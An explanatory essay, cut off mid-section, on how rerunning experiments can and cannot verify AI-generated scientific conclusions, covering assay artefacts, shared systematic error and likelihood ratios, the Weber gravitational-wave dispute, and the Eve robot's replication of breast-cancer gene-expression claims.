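# Checking AI-generated scientific conclusions by rerunning experiments when the right answer is unknown

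## What it means to rerun an experiment when no one knows the right answer

Rerunning an experiment means repeating it, or reanalysing its data, to check an earlier result. Scientists have expected results to survive this check since the seventeenth century. It has become more important because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose hypotheses, plan experiments to test them and, in laboratories with robots, run the experiments. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that machines now generate hypotheses much faster than experts can examine them, so checking limits the pace of discovery.

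Robots make reruns cheap, so rerunning an experiment is an obvious way to check an AI-generated conclusion. But a rerun only produces another result to compare with the original. Scientists want the ground truth, the correct answer to the question asked, and nobody has that for a new finding.

### One claim and three questions

Suppose an AI system reports that compound X slows the growth of a leukaemia cell line (a stock of cells that laboratories keep growing in culture). Real claims take this form. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a Google system in which several agents built on the language model Gemini propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The system proposed existing drugs, alone and in combination, to treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Human experts screened the proposals, and laboratory tests on cells then showed selective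 toxicity at clinically relevant concentrations.

In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) examines how much researchers can claim from such a result. For systems of this type, Li argues that they can claim only that the candidate has support under the reported search and assay conditions, not that it is a clinically validated therapy or that a biological mechanism has been established. Li calls the slide from the weaker claim to the stronger one "claim drift".

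Suppose the evidence for compound X came from a common growth test, or assay. A robot puts cells into the small wells of a plastic plate, adds compound X to some wells and plain solvent to others, and waits three days. It then adds luciferase, an enzyme that gives off light by using up ATP, the molecule in which cells carry energy. A well with more living cells contains more ATP and so gives off more light. The treated wells glow 25 per cent less than the untreated ones. The AI system reports slower growth and adds that compound X works by blocking a protein the cells need to divide.

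Three separate questions arise about this report:

- Did the measurement come out the same? A new plate should again show about 25 per cent less light.
- Is the measured quantity what the claim takes it to be? The instrument records light, and the claim is about cells.
- Is the stated cause right? Growth might slow because compound X blocks the protein, because it harms cells in some more general way, or because the batch contains an impurity.

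Most reruns bear only on whether the measurement came out the same.

### What each check would catch

The easiest check is to rerun the analysis on the stored readings. This can expose an arithmetic slip, an undisclosed choice about which wells to drop, or a reported number that was never in the data. Running the same program again also repeats any mistake in the program, so a fresh analysis by someone else is a better check. Neither can reveal a fault that arose before the readings were saved. Even rerunning the analysis is often not possible. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems, most of them for computational research, and found that 83 per cent had released their code but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

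A result is repeatable when the same laboratory gets it again under the same conditions. Repeating the assay produces new data, so if the 25 per cent drop came from a contaminated plate or a few wells the robot missed, it will probably disappear. But repeating the assay won't reveal a miscalibrated pipette that delivers double the intended dose every time, because the new data will contain the same error.

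A result is reproducible when other people or laboratories get it under similar conditions. This check is useful because written methods leave out so much. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) observes that a study can involve hundreds or thousands of choices, many of them barely conscious, such as the size of the flask, whether someone shook or stirred it, how vigorously and for how long. A second laboratory has different pipettes, different staff and perhaps a different stock of the cells, so an effect that depends on such details will tend to vanish there. But the check won't remove errors caused by the method itself, such as a fault in a luciferase kit that both laboratories use.

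Changing the assay helps check whether the light reflects living cells. A chemical that inhibits luciferase will dim the wells without harming the cells. *Compound Cytotoxicity Profiling Using Quantitative High-Throughput Screening* describes an extra control, run on every compound, to guard against such false positives. Other growth assays have their own weaknesses. The MTT assay relies on living cells to convert a dye into a coloured product, and *Direct Chemical Interference with the MTT viability assay* reviews substances that convert the dye themselves and so give the same signal as living cells.

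Errors can also hide a real effect. *The MTT assay underestimates the growth inhibitory effects of interferons* reports that the assay alone would have shown practically no effect from interferons, a family of immune proteins, although cell counts showed that growth had slowed. This was partly because the untreated cells, after several days in the same culture medium, produced less colour than expected for their number.

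Switching assays helps only if the new assay does not depend on the same doubtful link. Chan, Kleinheinz and colleagues (2013), in *A Simple High-Content Cell Cycle Assay Reveals Frequent Discrepancies*, compared direct cell counts with an ATP assay and with MTS, a relative of MTT. The ATP and MTS assays both measure metabolism as a stand-in for cell number, and for some types of drug they frequently underestimated how strongly the compound acted. Agreement between them would therefore have been weak reassurance. This is a shared error, meaning a fault common to several runs or signals that makes them agree for a reason other than the truth of the claim. For some compounds that disturb cell metabolism, *Critical Appraisal of the MTT Assay in the Presence of Rottlerin* recommends counting the cells or measuring their proliferation directly.

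The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the claim is that compound X slows cell growth and the rival explanation is that it only inhibits luciferase, another luciferase assay will show dimmer wells either way. The likelihood ratio of that result is close to 1, so the repeat barely helps to decide between them. A drop in a direct cell count would be far more probable if compound X slows growth than if it only inhibits luciferase.

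A result can also be checked without a new experiment by using a simulator, a computer model that predicts what an experiment would show. If the experiment found an effect from compound X but the simulator predicts none, the assay should be examined more closely. But many simulators are themselves trained on past data, and Ding and colleagues point out that such a model's confidence means only that its predictions were often right for similar cases. A new compound may resemble nothing in the training data, and the confidence figure does not reflect this.

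A verifier is a program, trained model or fixed rule that decides whether to accept a claim or result. A language model used as a verifier might flag that the report describes no solvent control, or that the percentages do not match the table. It cannot inspect the wells, so it could accept a well-written report of a misread plate.

### Three words that different fields use differently

A result is robust when it also holds after someone deliberately changes the materials, methods or conditions. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) apply this definition in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*. They call a published finding reproducible if it appears again in the same cell line as the original, and robust if it appears in a different one. A finding that isn't robust can still be true. For example, a compound may slow one leukaemia line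 but not another, in which case the original claim was true but applied to fewer cell lines.

*Reproducibility in automated chemistry laboratories using computer science abstractions* (Canty and Abolhasani, 2024) defines the terms statistically, with repeatability based on the spread within one set of results and reproducibility on the overlap between several sets. Both depend on which outcome is measured, since two laboratories might agree on a reaction's yield but disagree on its rate.

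The National Academies use the words differently. They call a result "reproducible" if someone gets consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and "replicable" if studies that each gathered their own data reach consistent results on the same question. So if a colleague reran the compound X analysis and again got 25 per cent, the National Academies would call the result reproducible, while Roper and colleagues would want to see it in new cells first. The Association for Computing Machinery once used "replicability" to mean reusing the original code and data. Roper and colleagues set the National Academies' terms aside because those terms emphasize computation, and Roper and colleagues' own terms are more useful for laboratory work.

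### Random and systematic error

Repeating an experiment reduces random error but not systematic error. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably.

Suppose that compound X truly reduces the number of cells by 5 per cent, and that it also inhibits luciferase enough to add 20 percentage points to the apparent reduction. Each assay then gives

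reading = 5 + 20 + random error.

If the random error averages zero and has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 4 points, averaging *n* independent assays reduces that typical size to 4/√*n* points. Averaging doesn't reduce the 20-point error that all the assays share, so the typical total error, √(20² + 4²/*n*), barely falls.

| Assays averaged | Typical random error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
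|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 20.40 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 20.10 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 20.02 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 20.00 |

After a hundred assays, the average is very close to 25, with a conventional 95 per cent interval of roughly 24.2 to 25.8. The repeats rule out chance as the source of the dimming, but they also produce a narrow interval that is far from the true value of 5.

Someone who knew about the 20 points could subtract them. But the JCGM notes that systematic error and its causes can be unknown, and its size is defined against a reference value, which a new finding lacks. The National Academies illustrate this with an archery target. A tight cluster of arrows shows precision, but nobody can judge its accuracy without knowing where the bull's-eye is, and a tighter cluster may only reflect a more consistent bias.

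### How an autonomous laboratory works

In an autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry out most of them. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the design to Eve, a robot system for early-stage drug discovery. King counts a laboratory as self-driving only if the results of one round of experiments determine what it does in the next.

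Each round has four steps. The software chooses an experiment, usually using a statistical model that predicts the outcome of each candidate and how uncertain that prediction is. For compound X, it might pick a dose between one that did nothing and one that killed all the cells. Robots then run the experiment, dispensing cells and compound and moving plates to the incubator. Instruments measure the result, and the software updates its model with the new reading before the next round.

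In this arrangement, a repeat takes little more than a few wells, some reagent and a place in the queue, so nobody has to spend a week redoing finished work. Canty and Abolhasani describe laboratories that scatter replicates among unrelated experiments, which lets a single site estimate how reproducible its results would be elsewhere. This is only an estimate, because the replicates share the same building, robot and supplier.

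Automation also improves record-keeping. The robots' instructions already specify volumes, times and temperatures, and the software can store these with the reagent batch and the instrument used. Any condition the laboratory logs this way is a recorded input. With enough runs, a statistician can estimate an input's variance share, which is the fraction of the spread in outcomes that a statistical model assigns to that input.

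Such logs record only what their designers thought to include. In an example from Canty and Abolhasani, a software command for transferring liquid specifies a source, a destination and an amount. A pipette, a pump and a hopper can all carry it out. The command leaves out the contamination that the pipette picks up on the way, so if that contamination slows the cells, the log will still show a correct transfer. King expects automation to make science more reproducible, but also lists the automation of error among its risks.

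### Proof, experiment and opinion

Some fields have a check that comes close to certainty. A mathematician can write a proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Rerunning the check adds almost nothing, because there is no random error to average away. However, the program cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

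Cornelio and colleagues give two reasons why this approach does not work broadly in natural science. First, scientists have no agreed set of axioms for deriving how the world behaves (quantum mechanics and gravity are not consistent with each other). Second, translating an informal problem into formal language can introduce mistakes. No one can deduce from first principles how leukaemia cells will respond to compound X, so someone has to grow the cells to find out.

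Ding and colleagues rank the checks in eight tiers. For each check, they ask whether passing it guarantees that the claim is true, and how hard it would be for an AI system to pass it without being right.

| Tier | Kind of check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal verifier | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that execute the output or score its steps | Coding agents |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Autonomous laboratories |
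| IV | Support from cited sources | Literature research |
| V | Stand-in rewards, including trained verifiers | Research loops run wholly in software |
| VI | Human expert judgement | Human–AI collaboration |
| VII | Agreement among AI agents, system logs | Multi-agent frameworks |
| VIII | The model's own judgement | Language models as judges |

Only Tier I guarantees truth. In Tiers II and III, a wrong mechanism can still produce a correct number, though a correct number is hard to fake. King's remark that nature is honest helps explain why experiments rank high. The physical world does not try to deceive the experimenter, and persuasive prose has no effect on it.

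A check in a higher tier does not necessarily reveal more. Recomputing the compound X analysis would fall in Tier II, above the assay itself in Tier III, yet it would provide no new information about cells. The ranking also rates simulators generously by grouping them with physical experiments, though Ding and colleagues put the confidence scores of trained simulators in the bottom tier. They note that the tiers classify checks rather than systems, so one report can contain claims at several levels, and they warn that the best-tested claim tends to make the others seem more credible.

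In the report on compound X, for example, a physical measurement supports the claim that the wells grew dimmer. The claim that there are fewer cells won't have comparable support until someone counts them. The claim that the compound blocks a protein rests, so far, on the AI system's own explanation, which is Tier VIII. Ding and colleagues stress that an assay shows whether a result occurred but does not test such explanations. Repeating the luciferase assay therefore won't test this one, but a different experiment might, such as one on cells with an altered form of the protein to which compound X cannot bind. If those cells slow down just as much, the explanation is wrong.

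## What repeated agreement can and cannot prove

Suppose the laboratory repeats the luciferase assay on compound X, and the treated wells again glow less than the untreated ones. According to probability theory, how much this should raise anyone's confidence that compound X slows the growth of leukaemia cells depends partly on the number of repeats, but more on how likely the repeats are to share a fault.

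### How a positive result changes the odds

The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 10 per cent chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

If an experiment can only come out positive or negative, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the experiment's power divided by its false-positive rate. Power is the probability of a positive result if the claim is true, and the false-positive rate is the probability of a positive result if the claim is false. With a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, both conventional targets in experimental design, the ratio is 16.

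Suppose that one in ten of the AI system's claims about new compounds is true. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, assume the same figure for hypotheses in cancer research, for simplicity. The first positive result then raises the probability that a claim is true to 64 per cent (odds of 16/9). A second raises it to 97 per cent, and five raise it to more than 99.99 per cent.

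Multiplying in this way assumes that the errors are independent. That is, if compound X does not slow growth, a false positive on one plate does not make one on the next plate more likely. This assumption is reasonable for random pipetting errors but wrong if compound X inhibits luciferase, because every plate will then tend to give the same false positive.

### The ceiling on a single setup

A setup is one particular combination of assay, instruments, materials and analysis. An artefact is a signal that comes from the setup rather than the claimed effect. Let *s* be the probability that the setup has an artefact if the claim is false, and assume that this artefact gives positive results as often as a real effect would. For compound X, *s* could be the probability that the compound inhibits luciferase, given that it does not slow growth.

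Write *p* for the power and *a* for the false-positive rate when there is no artefact. The probability that *n* runs are all positive is then:

- *p*ⁿ if the claim is true
- *s* × *p*ⁿ + (1 − *s*) × *a*ⁿ if the claim is false

Dividing the first by the second gives

likelihood ratio = 1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*) × (*a*/*p*)ⁿ]

Because *a* is smaller than *p*, the term (*a*/*p*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as the runs accumulate, but *s* stays the same. The likelihood ratio therefore rises towards 1/*s* and never exceeds it. Here are the figures for a claim that starts at 10 per cent, with *s* = 0.1:

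| Positive runs | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | Probability of the claim | Likelihood ratio, shared error | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 64% | 6.4 | 42% |
| 2 | 256 | 97% | 9.7 | 52% |
| 5 | about 1 million | over 99.99% | 10.0 | 53% |

With the shared error, the second run raises the probability by ten percentage points, and the next three together raise it by less than one. A hundred more runs would leave it at 53 per cent.

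The ceiling also applies when some of the runs are negative. The artefact would produce any given pattern of positives and negatives with the same probability as a real effect. So the probability of the pattern if the claim is false is at least *s* times its probability if the claim is true, and the results can multiply the odds of the claim by at most 1/*s*.

How much this matters depends on where the claim started:

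| *s* | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Ceiling for a claim that starts at 10% | Ceiling for a claim that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 53% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 99% | 91% |

An AI system that proposes hypotheses in bulk may fall in the last column, since a longer list of candidates often contains a smaller share of true ones. McElreath and Smaldino (2015) reach a related conclusion in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, using a mathematical model of a scientific community. In their model, replication gradually separates true hypotheses from false ones, but whatever makes first findings unreliable also makes replications unreliable. The false positive rate and the initial share of true hypotheses affect reliability most.

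Shared errors can also come from code or experimental design. Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Openness and Reproducibility* that two laboratories can reproduce each other's results because both run the same faulty code. Errington, Iorns and colleagues (2014) describe their plan to repeat influential cancer experiments on a large scale in *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*. They warn that if an original design had an unnoticed confounding influence, a faithful repeat would probably have it too.

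The assumption that the artefact imitates a real effect exactly is a simplification. A weaker artefact would eventually be detectable, because it would produce positives less often than a real effect should. An artefact that always gives a positive is also detectable in principle, because a real effect tested with a power of 0.8 should miss about two runs in ten. With such an artefact, ten positives out of ten are about as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, and the probability of the claim drops back to about 11 per cent.

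Nobody knows the value of *s* for a new claim, so the formula can't give a reliable probability for compound X. It is more useful for deciding what to do next. Someone could mix compound X with luciferase and ATP in wells without cells and see whether the light fades. If it didn't, and that result lowered *s* from 0.1 to 0.01, the ceiling on the probability would rise from 53 to 92 per cent. No number of repeats on the original setup could raise it that far.

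### What a second setup adds

If a second setup has artefacts unrelated to those of the first, the likelihood ratios from the two setups multiply. Five positives on each setup give a combined ratio of almost 100 and a probability of about 92 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for ten positives on one setup. Even one positive on each gives 82 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for two positives on the same setup.

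These figures assume that artefacts in the two setups are independent. If an artefact in the first setup instead gives the second a 50 per cent chance of having one, the probability that both mislead rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The highest possible likelihood ratio is then 20, and the claim's probability can't exceed 69 per cent. If the second setup always shares the first one's artefact, adding it doesn't raise the maximum probability above what the first setup alone allows.

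The philosopher Ian Hacking used a non-mathematical version of this argument. *Experiment in Physics* (1998), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by the physicist and historian of science Allan Franklin, recounts Hacking's example of small dense bodies that appear in cells. Ordinary, fluorescence, electron and acoustic microscopes all show the same pattern of dots. They work on different physical principles and have different systematic errors, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. Franklin adds that people need a theory of light and of the microscope to know that the instruments differ in the relevant way. Likewise, for compound X, only someone who knows the chemistry of the ATP and MTS assays can tell that they may fail together.

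Errington and colleagues distinguish direct replication, which copies the original method as closely as possible, from conceptual replication, which tests the same question by another method. A direct replication moves the likelihood ratio towards its ceiling, while a conceptual replication can raise that ceiling. When a claim's first result has a real chance of being noise, a direct replication should probably come first, because it takes few resources and the early runs raise the likelihood ratio the most.

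### What a failed rerun shows

A negative result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate). With the figures used so far, and no artefact, that is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers a claim's probability from 50 per cent to 17 per cent. This is substantial evidence against the claim, though weaker than the evidence a positive result gives for it.

Low power makes a negative result much weaker evidence against a claim. Errington and colleagues cite a survey by Button and colleagues that found a median power of 21 per cent in neuroscience. A negative result at that power has a likelihood ratio of 0.83, which lowers the probability of a claim from 50 to 45 per cent. The power of a rerun is also easy to overestimate, because researchers often calculate it from the effect the original study reported. If the true effect is half as large, a test designed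 for 80 per cent power has about 29 per cent. Exaggerated effects are common in at least some fields. Kane and Kimmelman report that in the project planned by Errington and colleagues, the median effect in repeats of positive findings was 85 per cent smaller than in the originals.

A rerun can also fail because someone did it badly. Errington and colleagues list analysis errors, variable reagents, missing controls and uncalibrated equipment among the possible reasons. Suppose 30 per cent of reruns are so faulty that they come out negative whether or not the claim is true. A negative result then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.46, and lowers the probability that the claim is true only from 50 per cent to 31 per cent.

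The third possibility is that the effect needs a condition that nobody wrote down, or that the second team did not think important. Buzbas, Devezer and Baumgaertner (2023) discuss an example from psychology in *The logical structure of experiments lays the foundation for a theory*. In a classic experiment on land and under water, Godden and Baddeley found that people recall words better in the setting where they learned them. Murre repeated the experiment for a television programme and did not find the effect. But other research had indicated that the effect appears only when the setting is distinctive enough, and Murre's design differed from the original in ways that made the effect less likely. Buzbas and colleagues conclude that the failure can neither confirm nor refute the original result.

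A missing condition limits what failed reruns can show, just as an artefact limits what successful ones can show. Suppose that, if a claim is true, there is a probability *m* that a laboratory's setup lacks a condition the effect needs, and that such a setup behaves as though there were no effect. Then no number of failures in that setup can multiply the odds that the claim is true by less than *m*. With *m* = 0.2, a claim that started at 50 per cent can't fall below about 17 per cent. A laboratory that has failed five times should therefore look for differences from the original experiment before trying a sixth time. Multi-laboratory studies can measure how large such differences are. Errington and colleagues see value in this search because it turns details that everyone had thought unimportant into things to test. McElreath and Smaldino find that publishing the failures may also aid discovery,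 even when the replications have less power than the original studies.

### The experimenters' regress

So far the power and the false-positive rate have been known. When scientists study something new, they may disagree about whether the instrument can detect it at all. In *Changing Order*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1985) calls this problem the experimenters' regress and uses it to argue against treating replication as an objective test. Scientists judge a detector by whether it gets the right answer, but when the right answer is in dispute, they need a good detector to find it.

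The regress is not a problem when everyone accepts some outside sign of success. Collins followed a physicist who struggled to build a type of powerful gas laser. In *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*, Franklin and Collins (2016) write that nobody doubted that the laser should work or that they would know when it did, because a working one could vaporise concrete.

Collins's main example has no such sign. According to Trimble's *Wired by Weber* (2017), Joseph Weber designed and built the first detectors of gravitational waves and operated them from 1965. These waves are ripples that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts when masses accelerate. Each detector was a large aluminium bar that a passing wave should set vibrating very slightly. Noise also makes a bar vibrate, so Weber looked for pulses that appeared in two widely separated bars at the same moment more often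 than expected by chance.

Weber reported that he had found gravity waves, but his pulses came about 1,000 times more often than calculations from Einstein's theory suggested, as Franklin explains in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Nautilus). Six other experiments found no waves. Weber's critics could say that an artefact in his setup produced the pulses, and Weber could say that their experiments had almost no power to detect waves. If a detector is equally likely to give a positive result whether or not waves are arriving, its negative results have a likelihood ratio of 1 and aren't evidence either way.

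Franklin replies that the physicists could measure a detector's power without first agreeing about the waves. They could calibrate it by feeding it a substitute signal of known size and checking whether it responded. The critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber's preferred nonlinear algorithm failed to detect such pulses, whether he or the critics ran it. The critics preferred a linear algorithm, but they also ran Weber's on their own data and still found no waves. The physicists exchanged data and programs to check one another's work.

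Franklin also lists specific faults in Weber's work. Weber admitted that a programming error had generated false coincidences between his two detectors. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart, so they could not have been registering the same wave. This second error is especially damaging because it shows that his procedure could find a signal where none existed.

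Collins answers that calibration didn't have to settle the matter, because someone could dispute whether the substitute pulses resemble gravitational waves. The critics had shown that their bars could detect electrostatic pulses. Weber could have denied that this was evidence about detecting gravitational waves, and Collins thinks he could have defended his claim for longer if he had. Weber could even have rejected the calibrations that used gravity, because they relied on the ordinary gravitational pull of moving masses close to the bar, which is not the same as a wave from far away. Collins says that he never called the critics irrational or replication impossible. Franklin (1997), in *Calibration*, concedes part of the point by listing the early search for gravitational waves among the cases in which the question of calibration is hard to answer.

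Collins is right that no calibration can rule out every defence of a disputed result, but each defence requires a further assumption, and some of those assumptions can be tested. For example, Weber suggested that energy stored in the bar might amplify a weak wave, which would explain why he saw so many. Franklin describes how Ronald Drever and colleagues tested this by putting pulses below the detection threshold into their own bar for two months. None became detectable. Weber also argued that the real pulses lasted longer than his critics expected, which would favour his algorithm. But Kafka and Schnupp, who made their experiment as similar to Weber's as they could, found nothing with either the linear algorithm or a reasonable approximation to his. These results did not prove Weber wrong beyond all doubt, but they meant that his claim needed more and more special assumptions to survive,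 and the rate of waves he reported had been far above what theory allowed from the start.

Collins and Franklin disagree about how the dispute ended. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) argues that the negative results were ambiguous, since any of the experimenters could have blamed a lack of skill, and that the controversy closed around 1975 after one critic, Richard Garwin, stated in print without qualification that Weber was wrong. Collins also points out that other specialists criticised all but one of the six failed replications. Franklin thinks the accumulated negative results were reason enough for the dispute to end. *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* reports that the two still disagree about method and interpretation, but both now agree that social factors affect whether scientists accept a result. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves*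 (2022) takes a middle position, which seems the most plausible. It argues that the experimental evidence alone may not have forced a resolution, but that physicists also had good reasons to find one side more credible.

### Why a result can be reproducible and false

Weber's critics could point to failed replications, but a false result that everyone can reproduce is harder to catch. A group of statisticians, philosophers and modellers has worked out how such results arise even when nobody cheats and every instrument works.

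*Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2019) begins with a simple case in which one of three possible models of a phenomenon is true, but scientists only ever test the two false ones against each other. The false model closer to the truth will usually win, and it will keep winning when others repeat the test with new data, so the result is reproducible even though it is false.

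Their full model is a simulated scientific community. One of 14 linear models is true, each being an equation that predicts an outcome from up to three factors and the interactions between them. At any time the community accepts one model as its consensus. At each step the simulation picks a scientist at random, who proposes a rival model and compares it with the consensus on 100 new data points drawn from the true model. A standard statistic, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, picks the winner, and the winner becomes the new consensus. The scientists differ in which rivals they propose:

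- Theory testers propose models that differ from the consensus by one factor.
- Boundary testers add interactions to the consensus model.
- Mavericks ignore the consensus and pick any of the 14 models.
- Replicators repeat the previous scientist's comparison with new data.

In simulations by Devezer and colleagues, a replication succeeded if the same model won again. They varied the mix of scientists, the noise, the statistic and the complexity of the true model, and ran each combination 100 times, with 11,000 steps per run.

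Across all the simulations, the reproducibility rate had almost no correlation with the time the community spent on the true model (−0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1). A community made up almost entirely of boundary testers reached nearly perfect reproducibility, yet took about 1,600 steps on average to find the true model and spent little time on it. Most of its comparisons were between two very different false models, so the same one won every time. Communities of mavericks found the true model quickly and spent much longer on it, but their results reproduced far less often.

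The overall correlation can easily mislead because it mixes communities that behave very differently. Devezer and colleagues say it mainly illustrates how complicated the relationship is. Within most individual communities, higher reproducibility went with more time on the true model. Results also reproduced more often when the true model was the consensus. True results do reproduce if the truth is among the candidates scientists test, the signal is detectable, and the statistical method is reliable.

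Some of the model's assumptions favour discovery. The true model is always among the 14, and the scientists have no biases and make no measurement errors. The assumption that the community has no memory works against replication, because one lost comparison overturns a consensus that has survived hundreds. Devezer and colleagues call this unsatisfactory. Their replicators also add nothing directly to the community's knowledge. The model is therefore good evidence that reproducibility and truth do not always coincide, but weak evidence of how often they diverge in real laboratories, where people remember which results have held up.

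Buzbas and colleagues define a reproducibility rate as the fraction of reruns that would give the original result if the reruns went on forever. Scientists can estimate this rate because the observed fraction approaches it as exact reruns accumulate. But the rate depends on the assumed model, the methods and the sample size as well as on nature. An analysis that returned the same answer whatever the data would have a rate of 100 per cent. The rate also depends on what counts as a match, and would again be 100 per cent if any numerical estimate counted.

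True results can have low reproducibility rates. In one simulation, Buzbas and colleagues estimated how often black ravens turn up in a large sample when the right answer is 10. They used eight versions of the experiment, which differed in the assumed probability distribution, the estimation method and the sample size. The original result was correct in every version, but its reproducibility rate ranged from near zero to high. In one of the worst versions, a Bayesian method started from an assumption centred on 1, and 30 observations were too few to overcome it. Buzbas and colleagues also drew reruns at random from all eight versions, as might happen if the original report left out its methods. The observed rate settled at about 60 per cent, the average of the eight, which would badly mislead anyone using it to judge that Bayesian version.

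The odds calculation shows why a reproducibility rate can't establish whether a claim is true. The rate measures how often the experiment gives its result in the world as it is. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often the experiment would give that result if the claim were false, and rerunning the same experiment can't measure that.

### The true effects that nobody reruns

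Replication projects nearly always start from positive claims, so they can find false claims that scientists accepted but not true effects that scientists rejected. Kane and Kimmelman show this gap by treating laboratory research on cancer as a diagnostic test that sorts hypotheses into those worth developing and those to drop. They use the results of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which Errington and colleagues planned.

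That project chose 50 influential papers and completed full replication studies of 17. Five reproduced important parts of the original, six gave mixed results, two were impossible to interpret and four failed. Kane and Kimmelman count half of the mixed results as successes, which puts the share of positive findings that hold up at 8 out of 17, or 47 per cent. Counting every study the project did not complete as a failure lowers the share to 8 out of 50, or 16 per cent. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, since laboratories with solid results may have been more willing to help.

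They then assume that 10 per cent of all the hypotheses are true and that 99 per cent of the rejected ones are false. With the 47 per cent figure, the research system gives a positive verdict on 92 per cent of true hypotheses and on 12 per cent of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 8. With the 16 per cent figure the ratio is 1.7, which is very weak evidence. (Both calculations treat a finding that reproduces as a true one, which a shared error would undermine.)

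The 99 per cent is a guess, but the likelihood ratio does not depend on it. If only 95 per cent of the rejected hypotheses are false, the share of positive findings that hold up is still 47 per cent and the ratio is still 8, but the system now recognises only 56 per cent of true hypotheses. Replicating its positive findings could not reveal that it was missing almost half of the real effects.

These misses may do more harm than false positives. Clinical trials will eventually test a drug that wrongly looked promising, but scientists have little reason to return to one that looked useless. Kane and Kimmelman expect the harm to be worst in neglected diseases and childhood cancers, where there are few competing laboratories that might discover the mistake.

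They suggest asking several laboratories to repeat experiments behind hypotheses that later work has confirmed, without telling them the original results. The share that fail would indicate how often the system misses real effects, but the work would be expensive. An autonomous laboratory could get a partial estimate more cheaply by rerunning a random sample of the candidates it has rejected, preferably with a different assay. Compound X's rivals may have failed only because the first assay could not detect their effects.

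## Automated reruns of published claims, by robot and by computer

Researchers have tested published claims with automated reruns, using robots to repeat biological experiments and AI agents to run the code behind computational papers. Roper and colleagues used Eve, the drug-discovery robot, to test claims from the breast-cancer literature that a particular drug changes the expression of a particular gene. A cell expresses a gene by copying it into RNA, which it usually then uses to make a protein.

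### How Eve tested 74 claims

Text-mining software searched 12,260 papers and extracted about 35,925 statements that seemed to report such effects. Roper and colleagues could not test them all, so they kept statements about genes that appear in two computer models of breast cancer and about drugs they could easily buy. They then narrowed the drugs to cancer treatments, drugs under study as cancer treatments, and common dietary supplements, which left 74 statements.

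Two teams tested the statements on Eve, months apart, with closely related protocols. They used two breast-cancer cell lines: MCF7, which has oestrogen receptors, and MDA-MB-231, which does not. Robots added each drug to the cells and, 24 hours later, broke the cells open and measured the RNA of the relevant gene by PCR, which copies genetic material until there is enough to detect. The teams compared this RNA with that of a control gene, GusB. No result influenced the choice of the next experiment, and people did some steps by hand, so Eve was not working as an autonomous laboratory.

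Roper and colleagues used a sign test to decide whether a change was significant. This test counts the replicates in which expression rose and those in which it fell, ignoring the size of the changes. If a drug has no effect, a rise and a fall are equally likely, so the probability that expression falls in all five of five replicates is 1/32, or about 0.03, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

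| Result | What it required | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | A significant change, in either direction, for at least one team in at least one cell line | 43 |
| Reproducible | A change in the direction the paper reported, in the same cell line | 6 |
| Robust (minor) | The paper used MCF7, and Eve found the same direction in MDA-MB-231 | 4 |
| Robust (major) | The paper used neither cell line, and Eve found the same direction in at least one of them | 12 |

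Roper and colleagues add the last three rows to get 22 reproducible or robust statements. They count one statement twice, because the cancer drug SAHA lowered expression of the gene CCND1 in both cell lines, so there are 21 different statements.

Only 6 of the 74 statements were reproducible in the strict sense, but the other 68 did not necessarily fail, because a statement could qualify only if its paper had used one of Eve's two cell lines. People who read the papers behind the 43 repeatable statements found that just 19 had done so.

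### How many passes chance could produce

Each statement had up to four chances to count as repeatable, because two teams could each test it in two cell lines and one significant result was enough. If a drug has no effect and each test has a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the probability of at least one false positive in four independent tests is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. If none of the drugs had an effect, about 14 of the 74 statements would count as repeatable by chance.

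| Tests per statement | Probability of a chance pass | Expected chance passes out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4 |
| 2 | 10% | 7 |
| 4 | 19% | 14 |

The published results do not show how many tests each statement had. A dash in the results table can mean either that a team found no significant change or that it did not run the test.

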